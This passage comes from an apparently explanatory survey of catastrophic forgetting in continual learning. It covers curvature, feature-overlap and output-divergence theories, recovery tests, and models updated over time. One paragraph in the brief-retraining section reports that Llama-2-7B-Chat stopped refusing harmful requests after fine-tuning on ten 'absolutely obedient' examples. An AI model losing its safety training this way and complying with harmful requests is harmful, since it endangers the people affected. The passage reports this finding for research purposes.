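Zhu and colleagues raise two further doubts about the simulated results. Developers often include standard benchmarks in a VLA's pre-training data, so apparent retention may partly reflect skills learned in pre-training. By their account, both March studies also scaled the robot's movements using statistics from the whole task sequence, including tasks the model had not yet learned. A deployed robot would not have statistics for future tasks. In the real-robot tests, using the first task's statistics throughout worked well, while recalculating them for each task disrupted earlier skills because the same model output then produced a different movement.

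These real-robot experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether sequential RL works as well outside simulation. Hu and colleagues ran 10,240 attempts per task on two of their LIBERO suites. At one minute per attempt, a single real robot running non-stop would need about a week for each task, plus time to put the objects back.

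## Theory: what determines how much prior knowledge is lost

Reinforcement learning, replay and low-rank training each preserved old abilities in some experiments and lost them in others. A theory of forgetting should predict which will happen. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the curvature of the old task's loss, the overlap between old and new features, the distortion of features by a new output layer, and the change in the model's outputs.

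### Curvature of the old task's loss

Training on a task ends near a minimum of its loss. Moving the weights away from that point raises the loss slowly if the surface around it is flat and quickly if it curves steeply upward. Mehta and colleagues use a bound they credit to Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020):

rise in old-task loss ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw ≤ ½ λ ‖Δw‖²

Here Δw is the change in the weights during later training, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old task's loss, and λ is the largest curvature in any direction. If Δw has length 0.1, the loss can rise by at most 0.05 when λ is 10 and 0.005 when λ is 1.

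The bound assumes that training on the old task reached a minimum and that the later change is small enough for the curvature to stay about the same. It also applies to loss, whereas forgetting scores usually count wrong answers. A model can become less confident in its correct answers, which raises the loss, without getting any of them wrong.

Mehta and colleagues proposed that pre-trained networks forget less because they reach flatter minima on each later task. Computing λ takes a lot of time, so they used a cheaper measure called sharpness. They searched a small neighbourhood of the trained weights, along 100 random directions, for the highest loss:

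sharpness = 100 × (highest loss nearby − loss) / (1 + loss)

If the loss is 0.50 and the highest loss in the neighbourhood is 0.53, sharpness is 2. The neighbourhood was ten times narrower for the text network, so its sharpness values are not comparable with those for images. The table compares the two starting points under plain fine-tuning, and its last column shows how much less the pre-trained network forgot.

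| Tasks | Sharpness, random start | Sharpness, pre-trained | Reduction in sharpness | Reduction in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five varied image datasets | 2.1 | 0.1 | 95% | 26% |
| Five groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes | 2.3 | 0.2 | 91% | 70% |
| Twenty groups of five CIFAR-100 classes | 2.3 | 0.1 | 96% | 65% |
| Five varied text datasets | 32.7 | 28.3 | 13% | 54% |
| Five pairs of Yahoo question topics | 10.4 | 8.8 | 15% | 64% |

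Pre-training lowered both sharpness and forgetting in every row, but not in proportion. On the varied image datasets, sharpness nearly vanished while forgetting fell by only a quarter. On the varied text datasets, forgetting fell by more than half although sharpness fell by only 13%. The reduction in sharpness on those text datasets was 40% when measured over a neighbourhood twice as wide, so part of the mismatch may come from how sharpness is measured.

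The distance the weights move does not seem to explain why pre-trained networks forget less than randomly initialised ones. Mehta and colleagues plotted the first task's loss around the weights reached after later tasks. The weights of pre-trained networks had moved about as far as those of randomly initialised ones, but the loss had risen less.

Results with SAM, an optimiser that looks for flat minima, are also mixed. In randomly initialised networks on the varied image datasets, SAM lowered sharpness from 2.1 to 0.7 and forgetting from 51.5 to 40.6 points. In pre-trained networks, it lowered forgetting from 38.3 to 25.6 points while measured sharpness stayed at 0.1. SAM may reduce forgetting for reasons unrelated to flatness. Alternatively, measuring sharpness along 100 random directions in a network with millions of weights may miss the few directions in which the loss curves most.

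The best evidence for the curvature explanation comes from an experiment that varied flatness directly. Mehta and colleagues pre-trained networks on photographs of house numbers, using one optimiser that favours flat minima and another that favours sharp ones. Accuracy was almost equal, at 92.0% and 92.4%, but the largest curvature was 339 in the flat networks and 1,417 in the sharp ones. The networks then learned handwritten digits in five tasks of two digits each. Forgetting was 4.3 points in the flat networks and 7.6 in the sharp ones, although results varied widely between task orders. Using SAM during the later tasks helped more than a flat start, reducing forgetting to 3.7 points even in the networks with a sharp start.

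Suitable starting weights can reduce forgetting without any pre-training data. MetaInit, an algorithm that rescales random starting weights so that the gradient changes little after one training step, reduced forgetting on the same digit tasks from 17.6 to 9.8 points. Some of the benefit of pre-trained weights could therefore come from where training begins rather than from what the network has learned about images.

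### Overlap between old and new features

The curvature bound assumes the worst case, in which the weights move in the direction that harms the old task most. Suppose a model has two weights, and the old task's loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0 along the second. A change of 0.1 in the first weight raises the loss by 0.05, but the same change in the second has no effect. Forgetting therefore depends on whether training on the new task moves the weights in a harmful direction.

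For an output layer, how much prior knowledge is lost depends on the features. Let the score for an image with features h be w · h. A training step on a new image with features h_B changes w by c × h_B, where c depends on the error and the learning rate. The score of an old image with features h_A then changes by c × (h_A · h_B), so it stays the same if the two feature vectors are perpendicular. If the model had fitted the old image exactly, its squared-error loss rises by ½c²(h_A · h_B)², which is the curvature formula applied to this case.

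Ramasesh and colleagues measure how far the features of two sets of images share directions with the "trace overlap":

S = Σ(h_A · h_B)² / √[Σ(h_A · h_A′)² × Σ(h_B · h_B′)²]

The sum in the numerator covers all pairs with one image from each set, and the other two sums each cover all pairs within one set. If each set has one image, with features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6² = 0.36. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular features and 1 for identical ones.

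ResNet-101, an image network with 42.5 million weights, was trained on the first five classes of CIFAR-10. The average overlap between those classes and the five it had yet to learn was then 0.907 in the network trained from scratch and 0.466 in the pre-trained one. Overlap and forgetting both fell as pre-trained networks got larger, but neither showed a clear trend with size in networks trained from scratch.

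This is suggestive, but Ramasesh and colleagues call it only a partial explanation. Pre-training and model size change many things besides overlap. The pre-trained network had learned to recognise similar classes in ImageNet-21k, so low overlap may partly reflect familiarity with the new images. Each task had its own output layer, so any interference must have happened in the layers below. Overlap in the inputs to those layers should matter for the same reason, but the researchers measured only the final features.

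The measure also fails to subtract what all features have in common. For example, two classes with features (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1) have an overlap of 0.92, although a classifier can easily separate them.

Less overlap does not always mean less forgetting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) found that forgetting was worst at intermediate overlap. One likely reason is that a model trained on one task needs little change to do a nearly identical one. A fall in overlap from 0.907 to 0.466 could therefore increase or reduce forgetting, depending on where forgetting peaks. The prediction is clear only for features that are close to perpendicular.

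### Distortion by a new output layer

To adapt a model to a new task, researchers often add an output layer with random weights and train it together with the pre-trained features. Kumar and colleagues (2022) used a two-layer linear model to show how this can damage the features. The random layer makes errors at first, and training corrects them partly by changing features that were already good. It changes those features only in directions that occur in the training data.

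In a small example, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the model computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Pre-training has set both b₁ and b₂ to 1. The correct answer on the new task is x₁ + x₂, so the feature already equals the correct answer and only needs an output weight v of 1. But v starts at a random value of 0.2, and every training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 1.

1. The model's first output is 0.2, which is 0.8 too low.
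2. Gradient descent splits the correction between the layers. With a learning rate of 0.01, v rises to 0.208 and b₁ to 1.0016. The other weight, b₂, does not change, because x₂ is 0 in all the training data.
3. At the end of training, v is about 0.79 and b₁ about 1.26. Their product is 1, so the model gets the training example right.
4. For the input (0, 1), the answer should also be 1, but the model gives 0.79 × 1 = 0.79.

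The remedy is to freeze the features, fit the output layer, and then train everything. In the example, v reaches 1 while b₁ is frozen. No error remains, so later training doesn't change the feature. With real data, some error remains after the output layer is fitted, so the features still change, but usually less. Setting the new layer to zero, as Ramasesh and colleagues did, protects the features only during the first step, and in the example v still ends at 0.79 rather than 1.

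In this model, the effect on old tasks is different. Suppose an old task used the original feature with its own output weight of 1. After the new training, its output for (1, 0) has risen from 1 to 1.26, but its output for (0, 1) is still 1. The old task gets worse where its inputs share a direction with the new data, as in the overlap explanation. Only the new task has an error on (0, 1), because its output layer adapted to features that changed unevenly.

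This explanation applies only partly to CLIP. When CLIP is fine-tuned with class names, the text encoder supplies the output weights, so there is no random layer to cause large errors at the start. Plain fine-tuning still lowered CLIP's Transfer score on MTIL by 25 points, so a large loss of zero-shot ability does not require a random output layer. Errors in the text-based predictions can also change the features, and CLIP starts with few of these errors on Food and many on Aircraft.

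The explanation applies directly when someone attaches a new linear classifier to CLIP's image encoder and fine-tunes both. The image vectors can then move away from the text vectors, which lowers zero-shot accuracy. Fitting the classifier before fine-tuning the encoder should reduce this movement. Language models usually keep their pre-trained output layer during fine-tuning, so their loss of prior knowledge needs a further explanation.

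### Movement of the model's outputs

Luo and colleagues derive a bound that does not depend on the model's weights or features. If a model's outputs on old tasks hardly change, its performance on those tasks can't change much either:

change in average old-task reward ≤ B √(HD / 2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. D is the mean KL divergence per token from the model before the new training to the model after it, measured on old-task questions with answers written by the earlier model.

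The proof starts from the fact that the average reward can change by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between whole answers. That divergence equals the sum of the divergences at each token, which is HD.

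With B = 1 and H = 100, a divergence of 0.0002 per token guarantees that accuracy falls by no more than 0.1, or 10 percentage points. At 0.02 per token the bound is 1, which is the largest fall possible. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the same 10-point guarantee requires a divergence of no more than 0.00002 per token. The bound makes few assumptions, but it is of little use for predicting how much accuracy a model that writes long answers will lose.

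Low divergence on old tasks guarantees that old abilities survive, but high divergence doesn't necessarily mean they were lost. For example, a model that used to write "The answer is 12" and now writes "12" has changed its outputs a lot without losing any accuracy.

To test the idea, Luo and colleagues measured D on earlier MRCL tasks after each stage of training. D stayed much lower with their method, CPO, than with GSPO, and the gap was larger in later stages. Forgetting was also much lower with CPO. This fits the bound, though two methods are too few to show how closely forgetting follows D.

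For small changes, the output explanation has the same form as the curvature explanation. If δ is the change in the weights, then

D ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly changing each weight affects the model's output probabilities on old tasks. It replaces the curvature matrix H in Mehta and colleagues' formula.

### Can divergence on the new task predict forgetting?

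Calculating the bound requires the divergence on old tasks, but *RL's Razor* found that divergence on the new task predicted forgetting closely in small networks and fairly well in language models. The paper notes that this is useful in practice because a foundation model has too many old tasks to test, while anyone training it can measure its outputs on the new task. Luo and colleagues reply that measuring divergence on the new task is reliable only when its data resemble those of the old tasks.

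Luo and colleagues are right in general. If a system sends the new task's inputs to a separate module and leaves everything else unchanged, its outputs on the new task can change by any amount without any forgetting. New-task divergence can predict forgetting only if a given change in outputs on new inputs brings a fairly predictable change in outputs on old ones.

The digit experiment in *RL's Razor* met this condition unusually well. All of its runs used the same small network and the same two tasks, so the relation between the two kinds of change could stay nearly constant. The relation may differ for another model or pair of tasks.

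Results from *Retaining by Doing* support this reading. Chen and colleagues measured divergence on 100 examples of each new task. The table shows six of their results for models with 1 billion (Llama) and 1.5 billion (Qwen) parameters. "Own answers" are those the model wrote before training, and a negative loss means an improvement.

| Model and new task | Training | KL divergence on the new task | Loss on other tasks (points) |
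|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general knowledge | SFT on own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama, general knowledge | SFT on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama, Countdown | RL | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | SFT on own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen, Countdown | RL | 34.9 | 0.9 |

After RL on Countdown, Qwen's divergence was almost 12 times as high as after SFT on its own general-knowledge answers, but its performance on other tasks fell only a fifteenth as much. Evidently, the same divergence can come with very different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. The two kinds of SFT on general knowledge are harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*, because the model and task are the same in each comparison, yet for both models the kind with higher divergence caused less forgetting. With only 100 examples,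 some of these differences could be noise.

Even divergence on old tasks can wrongly rank two models by how much they have forgotten. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B to answer science questions, first with SFT and then with RL. They report that the RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model, although its outputs were further from the original model's. This is consistent with the bound, which allows outputs to change without harm, but it counts against treating divergence as a direct measure of forgetting. Because the RL run started from the SFT model, RL may also have repaired earlier damage instead of avoiding it.

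Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL preserves the model's internal circuits. They searched for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the model used to answer chemistry questions. The RL model's circuit contained 68% of the heads in the original model's circuit, and the SFT model's contained 52%. Much of this overlap could arise by chance because the circuits are so large. The RL circuit included 51% of all heads and the SFT circuit 46%, so random selections of the same sizes would contain about 51% and 46% of the original circuit. The RL result is further above chance, but the evidence comes from a single small model.

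*RL's Razor* also gives a theorem for why RL should stay close to the original model. If the reward is either 0 or 1 and the set of possible models is convex, meaning that any mixture of two models is also in the set, RL converges to the fully successful model closest to the starting one. Neural networks do not form a convex set, so for them the theorem suggests a tendency but does not guarantee it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in another simplified setting, that RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT keeps only those in the demonstrations.

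The effect of SFT should then depend on how much the demonstrations differ from what the model already does. In that paper's experiments, all the demonstrations came from a Qwen3 model. A Gemma model trained on them lost abilities across a much wider range of tests than a Qwen3 model of similar size did. That Qwen3 model also scored higher than the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside its training. This supports the idea that how much training has to change a model matters more than whether the method is SFT or RL.

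### Shared mathematics, failed predictions

In simple models, most of these explanations describe the same process. New training changes the weights in directions set by the new data, and performance on old tasks falls to the extent that those tasks depend on the same directions. Curvature measures how strongly the old tasks depend on these directions, overlap measures how closely the directions for the new and old tasks coincide, and output divergence measures the resulting change in the model's outputs. Distortion is a separate effect that involves new output layers and mainly concerns how well the model generalises on the new task.

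The disagreement is over which quantity predicts forgetting in real networks. *RL's Razor* tested one taken directly from the curvature formula: the squared changes in the weights multiplied by their Fisher information on the old task, which should approximate D when changes are small. In the digit experiment, this old-task measure predicted forgetting much less well than output divergence on the new task did, contrary to what the theory would suggest. The changes may have been too large for the approximation, and the usual version of the measure ignores how changes in different weights combine.

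Changes in features were no better an indicator of lost knowledge. Features can change without harm if later layers change with them, so the amount of change alone is not a reliable measure of what the model has lost.

Another proposed explanation was that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. *RL's Razor* found that RL only seemed to change fewer weights because of rounding. The number format used in training, bfloat16, has so few digits that many of RL's small updates left the stored weights unchanged. With a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the network and performed just as well.

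CPO's success supports the curvature theory less than its derivation suggests. The derivation leads to a penalty on squared weight changes, each scaled by the weight's Fisher information. CPO replaces the Fisher information with each weight's earlier movement, which is a good substitute only under further assumptions about the gradients. CPO also works much better with absolute changes than with the squared changes in the derived penalty.

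## Recovery tests: is the knowledge erased or only out of reach?

When accuracy on an old task falls, the model may have either lost the knowledge or stopped using it. To tell which, researchers give the model help, such as a new output layer, a different prompt or a few examples, and measure how much accuracy returns.

A recovery test can itself teach the model the task. If brief retraining raises accuracy from 20% to 70%, the model may have kept its old knowledge or may have learned the task again. The right control, which few studies include, is a model that never learned the task but goes through the same test. If that model reaches 68%, only 2 of the 50 recovered points are evidence that the first model kept its knowledge.

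### A new output layer

An output layer multiplies the features by fixed weights, so it can fail when later training rearranges the features. Suppose an image has features (3, 1) and the weights for its class are (1, −1), which gives a score of 2. If later training swaps the two features, they become (1, 3) and the score drops to −2. No information has been lost, because new weights of (−1, 1) bring the score back to 2.

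Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, measured how much accuracy a new output layer restores. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on ten groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes in sequence, then froze the network and fitted a new linear classifier to the first group's training images. Accuracy on that group had been about 82% just after the network was trained on it. The table shows accuracy at the end of the sequence, in per cent.

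| Training | Original output layer | New output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| LwF (distillation) | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 61.3 | 76.0 |

Plain fine-tuning is 40 points behind the better replay method with the original output layer, but only 11 points behind with a new one. Davari and colleagues conclude that features often undergo "minimal forgetting". However, they trained the new output layer on all the first group's training images, and they did not test a network whose earlier training left out that group.

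Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, added this control. They trained a network on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. For each of the first nine tasks, they also trained a network on the same sequence without that task. Just after the task, a new classifier scored 12 to 23 points higher using the network that had learned it than using the one that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, this lead had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too little to distinguish reliably from zero. The network had lost nearly everything specific to the task, and the new classifier was relying on general knowledge of images that the other tasks also taught.

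For this reason, Hess and colleagues measure forgetting relative to what the network gained from the task:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a new classifier scores 70% before the network trains on a task, 85% just after and 71% at the end. Training on the task added 15 points, and 14 of them, or 93% of the gain, were later lost. With the original output layer, accuracy might go from 20% to 85% and then to 25%. That fall of 60 points is much larger, but it is almost the same share of the gain, 92%.

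Pre-trained networks do well on this kind of test. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) found that the networks' features lost almost nothing, even with very little replay. The features may have retained what training on the tasks added, or that training may have added little. A frozen transformer can already classify most CIFAR-100 images correctly using class averages, so an easy first control is to fit a new classifier to the original pre-trained model as well.

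Lanzillotta and colleagues also explain why the output layer needs more replay than the features do. A few stored images are enough to keep the classes separable, but many boundaries separate those few images perfectly, and most of those boundaries misclassify other images of the same classes.

### A different prompt

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a language model first infers which task the prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new tasks. If so, a prompt that looks unlike the fine-tuning data should bring back older behaviour. They changed the prompt, for example by translating it into another language, and recovered abilities that had seemed lost. Translation doesn't change the model's weights or add information about the answer, so the model cannot have learned the ability during the test.

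Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, searched for helpful prompts automatically. After training language models on a sequence of tasks, they took 100 questions per task that a model had once answered correctly but now got wrong. One model, when asked whether one sentence follows from another, replied "Health and Wellness", a label from a task it had learned later.

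For each question, an algorithm searched for a string of meaningless text to add to the instruction that would make the model most likely to produce the correct answer or the first fifth of a correct explanation. With these strings, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

This is weaker evidence of memory than it looks. The algorithm searches for a separate string for each question, with the correct answer as its target, so the string may push the model to that answer even if the model can't work it out. If searching for strings that produce a chosen wrong answer also succeeded nine times in ten, the recovery would be little evidence of what the model remembers. The main experiments don't include this check or a comparison with a model that never learned the tasks.

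In a second test, Sun, Yang and colleagues gave the models the opening words of a correct explanation. They found that the first fifth did not give away the answer, but it restored part of the lost accuracy in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model needed 40% of the explanation to recover fully on two sentence-comparison tasks, and a model with 0.5 billion parameters needed 80%. Portions that large may contain much of the solution.

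Sometimes a fine-tuned model scores lower only because of the form of its answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions they compared did worse on common-sense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points.

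The mathematics results show a similar effect. One Qwen model's score fell from 92.9% to 83.3%, but it had also stopped ending many answers with the line the scoring program looks for. Among answers that did include the line, accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 96.0% before training. This comparison could overstate the trained model's accuracy if it tends to omit the line on harder questions. Even so, most of the apparent loss seems to be due to formatting.

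### Brief retraining

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a test in which a model cannot quickly relearn what it has lost. ("Spurious forgetting" is their term for a fall in accuracy without a loss of knowledge.) They invented people with random birthdays, universities, employers and other details, and trained a small language model in three stages:

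1. The model learned statements about 100,000 people.
2. It learned to answer questions about the same people.
3. It learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

In the first 150 steps of the third stage, accuracy on questions about the first group of people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of that group and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%. When they did the same at the end of the third stage, it still reached 96%.

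One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model without the knowledge would score close to zero on the second half, however fast it learned. The test therefore doesn't need a separate control model that was never trained on the facts. The model still stored the facts but had stopped giving them as answers.

Their tests on existing language models lack this safeguard. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially resisted every harmful request in a safety test. After training on ten examples that told it to be an absolutely obedient assistant, it resisted none. After further training on ten refusals, it resisted about 99%. The model may have recovered its earlier safety training, but it may also have learned to refuse almost anything. It would help to measure how often the retrained model refuses harmless requests and how a model without safety training responds to training on the same ten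 refusals.

If the early steps of new training cause the loss, limiting those steps should reduce it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues froze the lowest layers of the small model during the third stage, which raised its final accuracy on the first group from 11% to 44% without using any old data. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Both figures are well below the 96% that brief retraining recovered, so the model still could not use much of the knowledge it had retained.

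### Facts that return without old data

Old facts can also come back while training continues on new ones. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each question, such as a person's home town, each group's answers came from a different half of the possible answers. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Accuracy on group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and then declined slowly.

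To explain this, they split the change in the model's scores for the possible answers to an old question a into two parts:

change in scores = c + v_a

c is the average change over all of group A's questions of the same kind, and v_a is specific to one person. Suppose the correct town, Boston, has a score of 5, another town in A's half has 3, and a town in B's half has 2. If c adds 4 to every town in B's half, the town there scores 6 and replaces Boston as the model's answer. Boston still scores higher than the other town in A's half, so subtracting c makes it the answer again. If v_a later lowers Boston's score to 2.5, subtracting c no longer restores the correct answer, because the other town in A's half still scores 3.

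Subtracting c from the trained model's scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The shared change helps at first because it favours all the new answers at once. But normalisation layers keep the overall size of the features fixed, so a large shared change leaves less room for what distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shared change becomes a hindrance and training partly reverses it.

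The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model, on facts it had learned in pre-training. When they trained it on invented people with random details, its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded in the same way, but when they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. This is probably because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared change stays useful and training doesn't reverse it.

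They then removed the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts after both kinds of training, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit used no old facts, so the model cannot have relearned them. This result is the best evidence here that a pre-trained language model can keep knowledge it no longer shows, although it comes from one fairly small model.

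### Accuracy after a few examples

Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, propose making recovery part of the standard evaluation. They trained image networks from random weights on sequences of up to 20 tasks and saved a copy after each task. Before testing a copy on a task, past or future, they gave it ten training steps on a few examples of that task. Without this extra training, plain fine-tuning often left accuracy on old tasks close to chance, but training on five examples brought it close to that of replay methods.

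Future tasks provide a partial control, because the network has not learned them yet. The same few examples raised accuracy much less on future tasks than on old ones, which suggests that the network had kept something from the old tasks. A network that had learned every task but one would be a closer control.

This result seems to conflict with the finding of Hess and colleagues that almost nothing specific to a task survives, but two differences between the tests could explain why. Inamdar and colleagues adapt the whole network, including any useful output weights left from the old task, while Hess and colleagues train a new classifier, which discards those weights. Inamdar and colleagues also use only a handful of examples, which gives a network without the knowledge less chance to catch up than a full training set does.

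Inamdar and colleagues also measure how quickly a network improves with each example, regardless of where its error starts and ends. They rescale its errors so that the worst is 1 and the best is 0, then average the area under the error curve. A lower score means faster improvement. A network whose error is 80% with no examples, 30% with one and 20% with two scores 0.33, while one whose error goes from 80% to 70% to 20% scores 0.67. In their tests, networks trained with replay methods adapted to new tasks more slowly than those trained with plain fine-tuning, even though they reached high accuracy after adapting.

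Accuracy after a few examples therefore depends on both memory and plasticity. The two are especially hard to separate in pre-trained models, which can learn some tasks from very little data. The original CLIP, for example, needs only five images per class to exceed 90% accuracy on satellite images. If a continually trained CLIP did the same, that would not be evidence that it remembered earlier training on those images.

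### When recovery is enough

Someone who has examples of a known task and needs the model to perform it again may not care whether the knowledge was retained or relearned. Davari and colleagues tested a way to recover tasks with little computation. They trained a network on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks with a loss that draws images of the same class together, then computed class averages from five images per class at the end. Average accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 35.5% for plain fine-tuning and 54.8% for replaying five images per class throughout training, which took about twice as much computation.

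Recovering old knowledge can weaken newer knowledge. The edit that restored OLMo's old facts also lowered its recall of the new ones. *HyperRepair* (2026) tries to avoid this by freezing the fine-tuned weights and adding a separate correction that can be switched off.

Easy recovery helps much less when a model has lost zero-shot ability. People use CLIP with new class names because they have no labelled images for those classes, so they cannot fit a new classifier or retrain the model on examples. A new classifier also repairs only the classes it covers. For these users, the full drop in zero-shot accuracy remains even if the features are intact.

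Recovery also requires someone to notice the loss. Ten examples were enough to restore Llama's refusals, but the researchers knew to restore them only because they had a test for refusal. Pre-training gives a model far more abilities than anyone can list or test, so nobody knows which of them need restoring.

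## Updates over time and in deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and their order, but once a model is in use, the world changes gradually and new data arrive with no marked boundaries between tasks. According to *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023), the most common response is to train a new model from scratch on the old and new data together. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues), a report on an October 2025 seminar of 23 researchers, calls this practice unsustainable. Both describe the field in general, and neither gives an update schedule for a particular product.

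### Image-text data from 2014 to 2022

Garg and colleagues worked out when each of 12.7 billion image-text pairs first appeared in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then tested how well CLIP models match images to captions from different years. On pairs from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's CLIP models, whose training data end in 2020, scored about 8% lower than models trained on more recent data. The newer models did about as well on these pairs as on those from 2014 to 2016, so the recent pairs were not simply harder. The gap was wider for captions that mention COVID-19.

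How quickly a model becomes outdated depends on the subject. The older models were about 1% behind on recent pictures for ImageNet's classes as a whole, but about 4% behind for motor vehicles. There was no such gap on pictures from Flickr.

Garg and colleagues compared ways of updating a model by training CLIP models on the data in seven yearly steps, from 2016 to 2022. The table shows results for a large subset of the data. The ImageNet accuracy is for the final model. The other scores measure how often the correct picture or caption ranked first, averaged over the models from all the steps.

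| Training at each step | Relative compute | ImageNet (%) | Earlier years (%) | Same year (%) | Later years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on new data only | 1 | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| Same, averaging weights with the previous model's | 1 | 45.8 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 40.9 |
| Continue, with a limited store of old data | 1 | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| Continue, with all old data | 1 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
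| Same, with extra training | 1.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Start again on all data | 4 | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

Replay mattered most for earlier years. Storing no more old data than the amount of new data in one step gave most of the benefit. With 50% more compute, continuing from the last checkpoint came within a point of retraining's ImageNet score while still using 2.7 times less compute than retraining.

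The fourfold compute saving in the equal-budget rows follows from how Garg and colleagues set the budgets. If each update uses compute C, T updates use TC. Retraining takes longer as the data grow, so it uses C + 2C + … + TC, which is (T + 1)/2 times as much. That is 4 times for seven steps and 2.5 times for the four steps of their smaller datasets. The experiment's finding is that this saving reduces accuracy only slightly.

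They also tested how much starting from the earlier checkpoint helps. On the Flickr data, a model that started from random weights at the last step reached 5.2% on ImageNet, while one that continued from the previous checkpoint, with the same data and compute for that step, reached 29.3%.

Relying on standard test scores can lead to choosing the wrong model. At the largest scale, Garg and colleagues filtered the training data with an existing CLIP model, which tended to select older pairs. The filtering raised scores on standard tests by 6% but lowered them by more than 5% on the time-stamped pairs.

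### A decade of web text

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with language models, using 114 snapshots of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated them on each later month, up to a total of 220 or 440 billion tokens. They compared this with training seven models from scratch, one about every two years, on 1.16 trillion tokens in all.

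The table gives each method's negative log-likelihood on unseen web pages, minus that of a model trained from scratch on all the months. Lower is better.

| Training | Tokens (billions) | Earlier months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New data only, with a falling peak learning rate | 440 | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| LwF | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
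| Equal share for every month so far | 440 | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half new, half old | 440 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new, half old, with a falling peak rate | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replay, the model performed well on text from new months but forgot old ones. A score of 0.082 means it gave a typical correct token about 8% less probability than the reference model. LwF, which distils from the previous month's model, did not change these averages. Giving each month an equal share of the tokens prevented forgetting but included too little new text, since by the end the newest month supplied less than 1% of the tokens. Reserving half of each update for new text worked better.

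The best continual method matched periodic retraining on old text and beat it on current text, with 62% less compute. Continuing from a checkpoint saves compute because each update keeps the benefit of all the earlier training. But the continual model had also trained on more tokens than any single retrained model, the last of which trained on 220 billion. When it was limited to 220 billion tokens too, learning in sequence gave worse results on earlier months than retraining did, with a score of 0.025 against −0.003 (lower is better).

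Replaying older text helped on some subjects and hurt on others. Combining half-and-half replay with a falling learning rate improved the score, where lower is better, from 0.070 to 0.039 on documentation for NumPy, a programming library from the 1990s. On PyTorch, a library released in 2016, it worsened the score from −0.002 to 0.070 because much of the replayed text was older than the library. Replay also helped on questions about mathematics but hurt on questions about programming, so a single replay ratio can't suit both kinds of subject.

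Average scores on general benchmarks barely reflected these changes, so they are of little use for judging whether a model is up to date. The model trained on only the first month averaged 48.5% on 22 standard tasks. After a decade of updates, the best continual model averaged 50.1%, and the retrained one 50.6%.

### Many small updates

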